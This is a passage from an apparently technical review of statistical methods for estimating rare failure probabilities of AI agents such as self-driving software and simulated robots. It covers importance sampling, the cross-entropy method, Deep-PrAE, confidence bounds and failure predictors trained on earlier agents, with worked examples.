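Other researchers have kept the soft barrier but changed other parts of the method. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (Eshra and Papakonstantinou, 2025) replaces the sequence of distributions with a single smoothed one and estimates its normalising constant afterwards. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sequence but drops the Markov chains. It extends a flow stage by stage, using a similar exponential barrier with levels fixed in advance,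 and then draws importance samples from the finished flow. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy with fewer samples than six other methods on ten test cases, and recommend the approach for probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or less. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) says that flows are increasingly used for this purpose in reliability analysis. In these methods the conditions for the final estimate are drawn from the flow, so the estimate will probably omit any failure region that the flow missed during training.

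## Importance sampling and the failures it can miss

Methods that draw their final runs from a trained flow are using importance sampling. If f is the operating density and g is the density the tester draws from, each failed run has the weight f(x)/g(x), and the estimate of p is the total weight divided by the number of runs. Its average is

∫ g(x) × f(x)/g(x) dx = ∫ f(x) dx = p,

where both integrals run over the conditions that lead to failure. Because g cancels, the estimate is unbiased for any g that has a positive density wherever the agent can fail in operation.

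The perfect density, h(x) = f(x)/p for failures and zero elsewhere, gives an estimator with zero variance, but evaluating it requires knowing p, the probability being estimated. In practice, the tester looks for a density close to h that a computer can sample from and evaluate.

### How the cost grows in the normal example

The earlier example had a single standard normal condition Z, with failure when Z exceeds a = 4.75. Its failure probability is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and sampling from a normal centred at 4.75 reached a relative error of 10% in about 540 runs. To see where this figure comes from and how it changes with p, start with the second moment of the weighted output Y. Squaring f and dividing by g gives a normal density centred at −a, multiplied by exp(a²). A normal variable centred at −a exceeds a with probability P(Z > 2a), so

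E[Y²] = exp(a²) × P(Z > 2a).

For a = 4.75 this is 6.3 × 10⁹ × 1.05 × 10⁻²¹, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹². Dividing by p² gives 6.4, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.4.

When a is large, P(Z > a) is close to exp(−a²/2)/(a√(2π)). Substituting this into E[Y²]/p² cancels all the exponentials and leaves

E[Y²]/p² ≈ a√(2π)/2 ≈ √(π ln(1/p)),

because a is roughly √(2 ln(1/p)). The number of runs therefore grows with the square root of the logarithm, from about 540 at one in a million to about 690 at one in a billion. The method is therefore logarithmically efficient and has polylogarithmic cost, but its relative error is not bounded. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, obtain the same growth as the simplest case of a result about many conditions.

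Half the runs from this sampler still succeed, and most real failures lie just above 4.75, so a narrower sampler seems better. One way to choose it is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(h/g) over failures, which measures how far g is from the perfect density h. The closest normal distribution has a mean of 4.95 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and 85% of its draws fail. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that its divergence approaches a constant of about 0.42 as failures become rarer. The estimate's relative error then converges to zero as long as the number of runs grows, however slowly.

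Yet this sampler has infinite variance. Its density falls faster than the operating density far above the threshold, so the weights there grow without limit. In a test of a few hundred runs the effect is small, since the draws reach about three standard deviations above the mean and only about 2% of failures lie further out. But with many more runs, occasional enormous weights slow convergence. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster when there are enough runs for both methods to work. Keeping the standard deviation at 1 avoids the problem but requires 540 runs, which is still a modest number.

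### A second way to fail

Now suppose the agent also fails when Z is below −5. This adds 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability, for a total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The sampler centred at 4.75 has about one chance in 10²² of drawing a value below −5. After 540 runs the tester will typically report 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with an apparent relative error of about 10%, but this estimate is 22% too low. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the apparent error to about 1%, but the estimate would still be about 22% too low.

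The estimator is still unbiased. A draw at −5 would have a weight of 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and over about 10²² runs a few such draws would make up the missing 22%. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version, with failure above γ or below −kγ for any k between 0 and 3. The relative variance, which the paper calls the relative error, grows exponentially in γ. If the number of runs grows only as a power of γ, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and the sample variance doesn't reveal that the lower region is missing. When k is below 1, the lower region is the more probable one.

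Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for how many runs are enough. The estimate converges to p if and only if the number of runs becomes large compared with the ratio h(x)/g(x) for nearly all failures x, when failures are drawn at random as they would occur in operation. The ratio is about 10 just above 4.75 but about 10²¹ near −5, and 22% of failures are in that lower region. If the lower region contained only a negligible share of failures, the tester could ignore it under this condition, which fits the argument of Bai and colleagues that minor failure regions need not matter.

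Observing many failures is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the example, about 270 of the 540 runs fail, all in the same way. Beh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges only if the expected number of sampled failures grows without limit, but that this condition isn't always sufficient.

### Covering every dominating point

The remedy is to sample around every dominating point. For independent standard normal conditions, Arief and colleagues define the dominating points as a set of points a such that every failure x satisfies

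a · (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one of them, with no point in the set that could be left out. Geometrically, draw the plane through a at right angles to the line from the origin to a. Each failure must lie on or beyond at least one of these planes. In the example the dominating points are 4.75 and −5. Drawing half the runs from a normal centred at each gives a relative variance of 7.4, so about 740 runs reach a relative error of 10%, and this time the error bar can be trusted.

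Arief and colleagues prove that a mixture covering all the dominating points has polylogarithmic sample complexity under certain conditions on the failure regions. Leaving one out can remove the guarantee, a result that Bai and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Glasserman and Wang, *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*. In the two-sided example, shifting the sampler to the single most likely failure gives a relative variance of 1.5 × 10²¹, compared with 770,000 for plain sampling, even though it makes failures hundreds of thousands of times more common. Before such counterexamples, this shift looked like the natural choice.

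One connected failure region can also have many dominating points. If an agent fails whenever the point defined by two normal conditions lies more than 5 from the origin, every point on the circle of radius 5 is a dominating point. *Importance Sampling for multi-constraints rare event probability* (2014) describes a problem with 2^d dominating points, where d is the number of constraints, so twenty constraints would give about a million. Its method avoids searching for them by exploring the failure region at random.

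If the failure region has an explicit formula, a computer can search for the points one at a time. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) finds the most likely failure, removes everything beyond the plane through it, and repeats until no failures remain. A tester who can only run an agent and watch the result has no such formula and has to learn about the failure region from runs.

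### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method picks the member of a chosen family of distributions with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from h. To avoid the 1/p or so ordinary runs that a single round of fitting would take, it usually works up to failure through easier thresholds, much as splitting does:

1. Draw a batch of conditions from the current sampler and record the severity scores.
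2. Set an interim threshold that a chosen fraction of the runs reach, say the worst 1%, but never make it stricter than the real definition of failure.
3. Weight those runs by f(x)/g(x) and refit the sampler to them.
4. Repeat for a number of rounds, then fix the sampler and use a fresh batch of weighted runs to estimate p.

If each round makes severe runs about a hundred times as common, three rounds reach a failure probability of one in a million, and the number of rounds grows with ln(1/p). But this depends on every refit succeeding. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither this method nor subset simulation has a full guarantee for black-box systems.

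The two-sided example shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose the family contains only normals with a standard deviation of 1. The member closest to h is centred at the average failure, 2.7, which lies between the two failure regions. About 2% of its draws fail, nearly all in the upper region. When the method refits to those failures, the centre moves to about 4.9 and the method loses the lower region. A wider normal or a mixture of two normals would help, but the tester would have to know that the extra flexibility was needed, and the early batches would have to contain both kinds of failure.

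### What a measured speed-up shows

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method to test self-driving software among five other vehicles on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway in California. They varied starting positions, angles and speeds from run to run, along with 404 weights in the neural network that controlled the other vehicles. They had trained this network to imitate people in traffic videos. The severity score was the shortest time to collision, and they estimated the probability that it would fall below various thresholds.

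For software that relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, the learned sampler produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. For software that used camera images, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs. O'Kelly and colleagues summarise these results as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. They also report a speedup of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world driving, but part of that comes from a simulator that runs up to 30 times faster than real time.

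These comparisons leave out the simulations used for learning. For the lidar software, the method ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations before the final batch of 100,000, or 600,000 in total. With a sixteenfold reduction in variance, the final batch is as precise as 1.6 million plain runs, so the method is about 2.7 times as efficient as plain sampling overall. With a twofold reduction, it is only a third as efficient. The camera software needed only 20,000 simulations for learning, so including them reduces the gain less.

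The estimates give some reason for caution. O'Kelly and colleagues tabulate eight probabilities, each estimated by plain sampling and by the cross-entropy method, and in seven of them the cross-entropy estimate is lower. For the camera software, all four cross-entropy estimates are between 44% and 67% of the plain ones. Neighbouring thresholds share runs, so the eight comparisons aren't independent, and chance could account for much of the pattern, but a sampler that missed some kinds of crash would also produce it. Their sampler could shift only within narrow limits, which they imposed to keep the weights numerically stable with about 500 conditions.

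None of these results is a scaling law. A sampler that always makes failures ten times as common, and weights the results to correct for this, needs a tenth as many runs as plain sampling, but that number still grows in proportion to 1/p. Showing logarithmic scaling takes either a proof or tests in which p falls by several powers of ten while the number of runs the method needs, including those used for learning, barely rises. O'Kelly and colleagues claim neither, and they leave to future work methods that cope better with many conditions.

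The same distinction applies to dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023 for driving tests. They train the surrounding vehicles to attempt dangerous manoeuvres when these are most likely to cause a crash. Most moments of driving are uneventful and add nothing to the training, so the method deletes them from the data and joins the safety-critical moments together. Weights correct for the altered behaviour, as in any importance sampling. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude, but these gains at particular crash rates do not prove how the amount of testing needed grows as crashes become rarer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes an earlier driving test by the same group as reaching larger systems with some loss of rigour.

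### Deep-PrAE and its upper bound

Arief and colleagues introduced Deep-PrAE in 2020 to restore a guarantee for black-box agents. The method learns a region that is certain to contain every failure, then estimates that region's probability, an upper bound on p, instead of p itself.

The certainty comes from assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making any condition more extreme never turns a failure into a success. Suppose a car's conditions are how close it is to the vehicle ahead and how hard that vehicle brakes. If the car avoids a crash at 20 metres with braking of 4 m/s², then under this assumption it will also avoid one at any longer distance with gentler braking. Each successful run therefore proves that a whole rectangle of conditions is safe.

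The method has two stages. In the first, the tester runs the agent on conditions spread widely over the space and trains a neural network to separate failures from successes. The tester then adjusts the network to label more conditions as failures, until every condition it labels safe lies inside one of the proven rectangles. This ensures that no failure is labelled safe, though many successes may be labelled as failures. In the second stage, an optimiser finds the dominating points of the region labelled as failure, and importance sampling estimates that region's probability. This stage uses the network's labels, so it needs no further runs of the agent.

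Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate: with a number of samples polynomial in ln(1/p), the estimate falls below (1 − ε)p with probability less than δ. This limits the chance of a serious underestimate but places no limit on overestimates, so a rule that always reported a failure probability of 1 would satisfy it. The method's value therefore depends on how closely the learned region fits the real one. The proof allows the number of first-stage runs to stay constant as p shrinks, which doesn't ensure a close fit. Arief and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that the bound is tight if the network is expressive enough, and correct but conservative if it is weak.

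All of this also depends on orthogonal monotonicity. An agent that fails at both extremes of a condition, as in the two-sided example, violates it. A car that copes with bright light and with darkness, but not with the glare of a low sun in between, would also violate it.

### Deep Importance Sampling

Deep Importance Sampling keeps the neural network and the search for dominating points but does not provide the certificate. The network only determines where to sample. The tester runs the agent on every final draw and weights the real outcomes, so the method estimates p itself instead of an upper bound. On two problems, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* compares the method with Deep-PrAE and with a version of Deep-PrAE that collects its first-stage runs in several batches. In the driving problem, one car cuts in front of the tested car while another follows close behind. In the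 other, random noise on 32-by-32-pixel images makes a traffic-sign classifier misread a sign it normally recognises.

| Method | Driving: samples for 20% relative error | Driving: estimate ÷ reference | Signs: samples for 10% relative error | Signs: estimate ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 431,210 | 1 | 18,181,798 | 1 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
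| Deep-PrAE | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Deep-PrAE in batches | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

Deep-PrAE's bounds are valid but 5 to 14 times too high, which could hide a real difference between two cars. This partly explains its small sample counts, since an error of 10% is easier to achieve when the estimated number is larger. Deep Importance Sampling comes within 2% of the reference values, using 2.4 times fewer samples than plain sampling on the driving problem and 43 times fewer on the signs.

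The agreement on the signs is weaker evidence than it looks. The problem has far more than a hundred dominating points, but the search stopped after the first hundred, which took 72 hours to find. An incomplete set can lead to an underestimate with a small error bar. The plain sample size implies a misclassification rate of about 5.5 in a million, and a batch of 100,000 plain runs contained one misclassification. If the reference value used a million plain runs, as it did for the driving problem, it would rest on five or six misclassifications and have a relative error of over 40%, so an estimate that was a quarter too low could easily go unnoticed.

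The researchers also varied the noise and found that the advantage over plain sampling rose from a factor of about 2 for common misclassifications to 659 for the rarest. This is closer to a test of scaling than a single speed-up, but for the rarest case they calculated the computation plain sampling would need, because running it would have taken too long. As with neural bridge sampling, a growing advantage over plain sampling can't distinguish growth as a power of the logarithm from growth as, say, the cube root of 1/p.

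### When many conditions must go wrong together

So far the normal example has had only one condition. Bai, Dieker and Lam consider an agent that fails only when all of d independent normal conditions exceed a threshold t. This failure region has a single dominating point, the corner where every condition equals t, so the tester knows exactly where to centre the sampler. The second moment is the product of d identical factors:

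E[Y²]/p² = [exp(t²) × P(Z > 2t) / P(Z > t)²]^d.

For large t, each factor is about 1.25t, so the relative variance grows as t^d. With d fixed, t^d grows as (ln(1/p))^(d/2), so the method remains logarithmically efficient, but the exponent can be large. The table applies the formula to failures that all have a probability of one in a million, so the threshold falls as conditions are added.

| Conditions that must coincide | Threshold for each | Runs for 10% relative error |
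|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 540 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 37,000 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 870,000 |
| 20 | about 0 | about 100 million |

With twenty conditions the gain has disappeared. Each condition has an even chance of exceeding its threshold, so the corner is at the centre of the operating distribution and the sampler is the same as plain sampling. Failure is rare because all twenty thresholds have to be exceeded at once, and shifting the average conditions doesn't address that. If failures become rarer because more conditions have to coincide, rather than because the thresholds rise, the second moment grows exponentially in d. Bai, Dieker and Lam show that logarithmic efficiency can then fail altogether.

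The number of conditions does not always cause this trouble. Suppose instead that failure depends on one weighted sum of a thousand normal conditions. In the direction of that sum the problem is the same as with one condition, and 540 runs are still enough for a tester who knows the direction. The difficulty is in learning it. Beh and colleagues calculate how errors in a fitted normal add to its Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they cite a rule by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of runs required is roughly the exponential of that divergence. If the sampler's direction is off by an angle θ and its standard deviation stays at 1, the two results together multiply the required runs by about

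exp(½ m² sin²θ),

where m is the average of the weighted sum among failures, about 4.9 at one in a million. An error of 30 degrees costs a factor of about 20, and an error of 45 degrees a factor of about 450. Since m² is close to 2 ln(1/p), this factor is roughly (1/p) raised to the power sin²θ. A fixed error in the direction therefore turns logarithmic growth into a power of 1/p, and the sampler has to become more accurate as failures become rarer.

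### Bounds with a stated confidence

A tester who suspects that the sampler has missed something can include some ordinary runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, do this with a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction α of the runs from a sampler aimed at likely failures and the rest from the operating distribution. The combined density is never less than (1 − α)f(x), so no weight can exceed

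W = 1/(1 − α).

Defensive sampling limits the damage from a missed region but doesn't find the region efficiently. In the two-sided example, setting α = 0.5 and aiming half the runs at 4.75 cuts the largest possible weight from over 10¹⁵ to 2. But the lower region shows up only in the ordinary runs, about once in seven million runs overall. Reaching a true relative error of 10% therefore takes about 34 million runs, compared with 77 million for plain sampling and 740 runs for a mixture centred on both dominating points.

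Bounded weights make it possible to prove an upper bound on p that holds for a finite number of runs without relying on a normal approximation. The result is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that p lies below the calculated bound with a confidence of at least 1 − β. The bound is

average weighted failure + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The last term protects against failures that the runs happened to miss, so a small sample variance alone can't produce an overconfident bound.

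That protection requires about 1/p runs. At 95% confidence, the last term is at least 8.6/N, even if no run fails and V is zero. Certifying a failure probability below one in a million therefore takes at least 8.6 million runs, more than the three million failure-free runs that plain sampling needs by the rule of three. The method saves runs when the tester wants a bound very close to p. With α = 0.5 and an ideal sampler for the other half, a bound within 1% of p takes roughly 1,700/p runs, compared with about 27,000/p for plain sampling. The saving grows as the bound tightens, but the number of runs remains proportional to 1/p.

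Dietrich and colleagues build the targeted sampler by fitting a statistical model to the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and enclosing the predicted failures in a simple shape. One of them works at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV describes the procedure as three steps (find, target and certify) and says that α balances an aggressive search for failures against robustness to errors in the model.

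In an adaptive cruise control problem with a failure probability of 0.00845, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the plain bound's gap shrank as 1/√N. They also tested a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. A million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. Both systems fail about once in a hundred runs, so plain sampling would produce thousands of failures in a million runs. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound would dominate unless the number of runs rose in proportion to 1/p.

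## When a run reports only success or failure

The last term in the bound of Dietrich and colleagues makes the number of runs grow as 1/p. A better formula wouldn't remove that growth, because every method needs about 1/p runs if the tester assumes nothing about where the agent fails and learns from each run only whether it failed. Logarithmic growth always depends on extra information about the agent. The proof is short and shows what kind of information could help.

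### Why adaptive search doesn't help

Suppose the agent works in M possible conditions, all equally likely, and fails in k of them, so that p = k/M. The tester has no information about which k conditions fail, so we treat the failing set as random, with every set of k conditions equally likely. The tester makes n runs and may use all earlier results to choose the condition for each new run.

Until a run fails, every result is the same. A method that makes no random choices therefore works through a fixed list of conditions, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, until it meets a failure, and anyone could write down that list before the test. Each condition on the list has a probability of k/M = p of belonging to the failing set. The chance that at least one of them belongs to it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

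P(at least one failure in n runs) ≤ np.

A method that makes random choices in effect picks one of these lists at random, so the same limit applies. Because the limit is on the average over all possible failing sets, every method has some failing set for which its chance of finding a failure is at most np.

If the failure probability is one in a million, a squared-logarithm method with a constant of 1 would allow 19,100 runs to reach a relative error of 10%. Without further information, the chance that any of those runs fails is at most 1.9%. If the failure probability is one in a billion, the method would allow 42,900 runs, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.004%.

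A test without failures also can't distinguish an agent with failure probability p from one with p/10, because the results are identical. Suppose a method gives an estimate within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time for both agents. The two acceptable intervals don't overlap, so after n successes the estimate can be right for only one agent. If a is the chance that it is right for the first, then

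0.95 ≤ np + a and 0.95 ≤ np/10 + (1 − a).

Adding the two gives np ≥ 0.82, or at least 820,000 runs when p is one in a million.

*Basic quantum subroutines* (2023) includes a proof of a lower bound on the number of runs needed for finer accuracy. Whichever untested condition the method chooses next, its chance of failing is the number of remaining failures divided by the number of untested conditions. The results therefore have the same distribution as random draws without replacement, and only the total number of failures is informative. Telling k failing conditions from k(1 + δ) takes at least a constant times 1/(δ²p) runs, unless testing all M conditions takes fewer. Plain sampling needs about 1/(e²p) runs for a relative error of e, so other methods can improve on it only by a constant factor in this setting.

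Being able to draw failing conditions at random may not help a tester much. *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials* (2019) covers this case. The tester can estimate the number of failing conditions, k, from how often draws repeat, because R draws contain about R²/(2k) matching pairs, but getting any repeats takes around √k draws. If an agent has 10¹⁸ possible conditions and a failure probability of one in a million, it fails in 10¹² of them, so the tester would need about a million random failures.

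### What can lift the limit

The proof relies on the assumptions that all successes look the same and that every set of conditions is equally likely to be the one that fails. Extra information can help only if it makes at least one of these assumptions false.

Fewer runs can be enough when something is known about the shape of the failure region. Suppose an agent fails only when the wind exceeds some unknown strength. Wind strengths can be ranked from 0 to 1 by how often the wind is weaker in operation. The agent then fails in the top fraction p of this range, where p is its failure probability. A run at the midpoint shows which half contains the threshold, and each further run halves the remaining range. After 24 runs the remaining range is narrower than 10⁻⁷, which determines a failure probability of one in a million to within 10%. The same relative precision for one in a billion takes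 34 runs. Each run still reports only success or failure, so the saving comes entirely from assuming that a stronger wind is never safer. Deep-PrAE makes a similar assumption for several conditions at once.

Smoothness is a weaker assumption. The method of Bernard and colleagues divides the space of conditions into cubes and runs the agent at the centre of each. Because the score can change only so much within a cube, a score at the centre that is far enough from the failure threshold determines whether the agent succeeds or fails throughout the cube. The method splits the remaining cubes and repeats. The guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the score can change, a bounded operating density, and a score that isn't too flat near the threshold.

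With one condition, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on p then halves after every fixed number of runs, so the total number of runs grows with ln(1/p). With d conditions, the number of runs that guarantees a gap of, say, a tenth of p grows as 1/p^(d−1). This growth matches that of plain sampling for two conditions and is steeper for three. Bernard and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates under the same assumptions, so smoothness alone keeps the number of runs logarithmic in 1/p only when there is a single condition.

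A severity score distinguishes between successful runs, provided that it varies where the tester needs guidance. In an example from Lipkis and Agogino, a simulated drone fails if random changes in altitude carry it down 15 metres in five steps. The exact probability of failure is 9.85 × 10⁻¹². Their method, which used the remaining distance to failure and about ten million runs, estimated it as 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of a factor of about 1.8. If the failing conditions had been an arbitrary set and each run had reported only success or failure, no method could have had more than a one in 10,000 chance of finding even one failure in that many runs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) presents a method intended to need hundreds of runs instead of thousands, but it also relies on a continuous output that the tester can compare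 with a threshold.

With access to the agent's internals, testers can compute gradients, as in neural bridge sampling, or formally prove that a whole region is safe. Gradients also require a differentiable simulator, and formal proofs have mostly been practical for small networks.

Testers can use data from related agents to identify where a new agent is likely to fail before they have seen it fail. This assumes that the related agents fail in similar conditions to the new one.

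### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues take their extra information from earlier versions of the same agent. An agent fails more often early in training, and the training process can record the conditions and outcome of every run. They use these records to train a failure predictor, a network that estimates ρ(x), the probability that a run starting from conditions x ends in failure. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions, so the tester can get a prediction for the finished agent.

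They discard the earliest records, when the agent failed very often, and keep the last 150,000 runs for the simulated racing car and 200,000 for the humanoid. A small network was enough to predict the car's failures. The humanoid's later versions seldom fell, so to make fuller use of the few recorded falls, its predictor looks up the 32 most similar starting poses and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to the closest.

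Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the conditions multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an earlier version of the agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, the same number of runs produces 100 times as many failures from which to learn which conditions are difficult. The predictor may badly misjudge how weak the final agent is, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of the conditions nor the density used for importance sampling.

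To search for a failure, the tester draws 10,000 poses (or 1,000 tracks) from the operating distribution, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until a run fails. To estimate p, the tester draws conditions from the operating distribution, keeps each with probability √ρ(x), and runs the agent on those that remain. Weighting each failure in proportion to 1/√ρ(x) makes the estimate unbiased.

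### Why the square root

The square root appears because the tester controls only part of the randomness. The same pose can end in a fall on one run and not on the next. With f as the operating density and g as the sampling density, as before, the second moment of the weighted outcome is

∫ g(x) × (f(x)/g(x))² × ρ(x) dx = ∫ f(x)² ρ(x)/g(x) dx.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (∫ f(x)√ρ(x) dx)², with equality only when g(x) is proportional to f(x)√ρ(x). If the conditions fully determine the outcome, ρ(x) is always 0 or 1, so √ρ(x) = ρ(x) and the minimizing g is the operating distribution restricted to failures.

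Suppose one pose in 10,000 always leads to a fall, and one in 100 leads to a fall 1% of the time. Each kind adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability. Plain sampling takes 500,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10%. Weighting poses by their chance of failure splits the runs equally between the two kinds and takes about 4,950. Weighting by the square root of that chance takes about 2,930, with ten elevenths of the runs going to the second kind. The second kind needs more runs because its outcomes vary, while a few runs are enough for the first.

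*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates error rates of language models, gives the ideal density as proportional to the failure chance itself. That is correct only if the same conditions always produce the same outcome. In the example with two kinds of pose, a density proportional to the failure chance would take about 70% more runs than one proportional to its square root.

The formula also implies a limit on how much any predictor can reduce the number of runs. If every dangerous condition has the same failure chance b, even a perfect predictor leaves a relative variance of 1/b − 1. At b = 3%, a relative error of 10% takes about 3,200 runs. If training makes the agent safer by lowering b in those same conditions, the required number of runs grows as 1/b, as fast as with plain sampling. If all the randomness is outside the tester's control, b equals p and the predictor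 doesn't reduce the number of runs.

### What the predictor saved

The table shows Uesato and colleagues' results. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures give the number of runs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true value.

| Task | Agent | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
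| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate p | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate p | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The largest plain-sampling figure is easy to check. With an average of 4.6 falls in 510,000 runs, the chance of seeing none is e^(−4.6), or about 1%, and the chance of seeing exactly one is about 4.5%. Zero or one fall gives an estimate below the interval, while two falls are enough to reach it, so plain sampling misses the interval about 5% of the time, as reported.

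The predictor's figures are impossible without extra information. With 15,000 runs and no other information, the chance of observing even one fall is at most 14%, whatever the method. Searching for failures saves far more testing than estimating their probability does, because a search can concentrate on the riskiest known conditions, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

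Replaying old failures worked much less well. When Uesato and colleagues reran the poses that had caused falls in training, the median search took 10,000 runs to find a failure. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those poses but still fell from others, and its search took 220,000 runs.

The predictor also helped choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid controller, including the 36 that plain sampling couldn't rank. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

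These reductions don't count the runs that produced the training records. That is fair for a developer who already has the records, but an outside tester might have to produce them. Adding the 200,000 recorded runs brings the total for the humanoid to 215,000, less than half of what plain sampling needs. For the car, the total is about 151,000 runs, nearly 14 times as many as plain sampling needs.

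Uesato and colleagues didn't compare their method with splitting or the cross-entropy method because, they argued, a binary result gives those methods too little information. But the lowest height of the humanoid's head during a run would be a natural severity score. Splitting would also have needed repeatable runs, which their setting rules out, so the comparison might have required a different simulator.

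### Two speed-ups are not a scaling law

Like the driving speed-ups of O'Kelly and colleagues, the savings of 14 and 34 times don't show how the number of runs grows as failures become rarer. They come from two agents with different predictors, on tasks that differ in too many ways to support any growth law. From the car to the humanoid, the number of runs rises by a factor of 46 with plain sampling and 20 with the predictor. Fitting a growth law to these figures would give about (1/p)^0.78 for the runs with the predictor, far from a squared logarithm, which would rise only by a factor of about two.

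The number of runs needed to find a failure will probably rise as an agent becomes safer. Even the poses the humanoid predictor ranked most dangerous out of 10,000 led to a fall only about 3% of the time. Choosing from 100,000 candidates cut the median search from 33 runs to 11, so the predictor could still find riskier poses. But larger pools can't keep shortening the search once the agent has no very risky poses left.

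### When the final agent fails in a new way

The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same conditions as its predecessors. Suppose half of the humanoid's falls come from a new kind of pose that always causes a fall, but the predictor gives it a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If the average of √ρ over all poses is 0.01, the sampler draws the new kind about once in 2.2 million runs, ten times less often than plain sampling. A test of 15,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the resulting estimate will be half the true failure probability.

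Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. They argue that their predictors did cover the failures, because otherwise the large weights would have ruined the estimates. The factor-of-three criterion is too loose to show this, since an estimate that missed half the failures would pass. They also report an advantage for stricter factors. They could check their estimates against reference values from five million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, which a tester who needs the predictor won't have.

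They give two further replies. The first is that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk. A uniform overestimate cancels out, but predicting a higher risk for unfamiliar conditions relative to familiar ones does protect the tester. The humanoid predictor does this to some extent, since it gives a higher failure chance when a pose is unlike anything in its records. The second reply is that the tester can replace the square root with a smaller power of ρ, which spreads the runs more evenly.

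Their other reply is to run plain sampling alongside the predictor and use the plain estimate if it finds several failures. The test then never takes more than twice as many runs as plain sampling alone, which limits the loss of efficiency but not the error. When failures are too rare for the plain runs to find any, the tester has to trust the predictor, and a new kind of failure goes undetected.

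### Later failure predictors

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, point out that a predictor based on starting conditions doesn't suit tests in which something can disturb the agent at every step. For such tests they train an adversary, such as a simulated pedestrian who tries to cause a collision, and reuse what it learned from earlier systems. They distinguish an agent that gradually improves from a set of equally capable agents with different weaknesses, such as cars with blind spots in different directions. A sequence of disturbances that makes one of these cars fail may not work on another.

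Continuing to train the old adversary on the new system often gave worse results than starting from scratch. The preferred method trains a fresh adversary alongside the old ones and learns which to rely on in each situation. It searches for the most likely failure rather than estimating p, but estimators that simply reuse an old adversary could have the same problem.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a failure predictor both to train robots and to test them. They train the predictor on runs of the robot's current controller and update it as the controller improves. They treat its output as a ranking of risk, not a probability, and sample from a defensive mixture with a small uniform share (1% at each step for their four-legged robot). The importance weight for one step can therefore reach 100, and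 weights multiply over a run.

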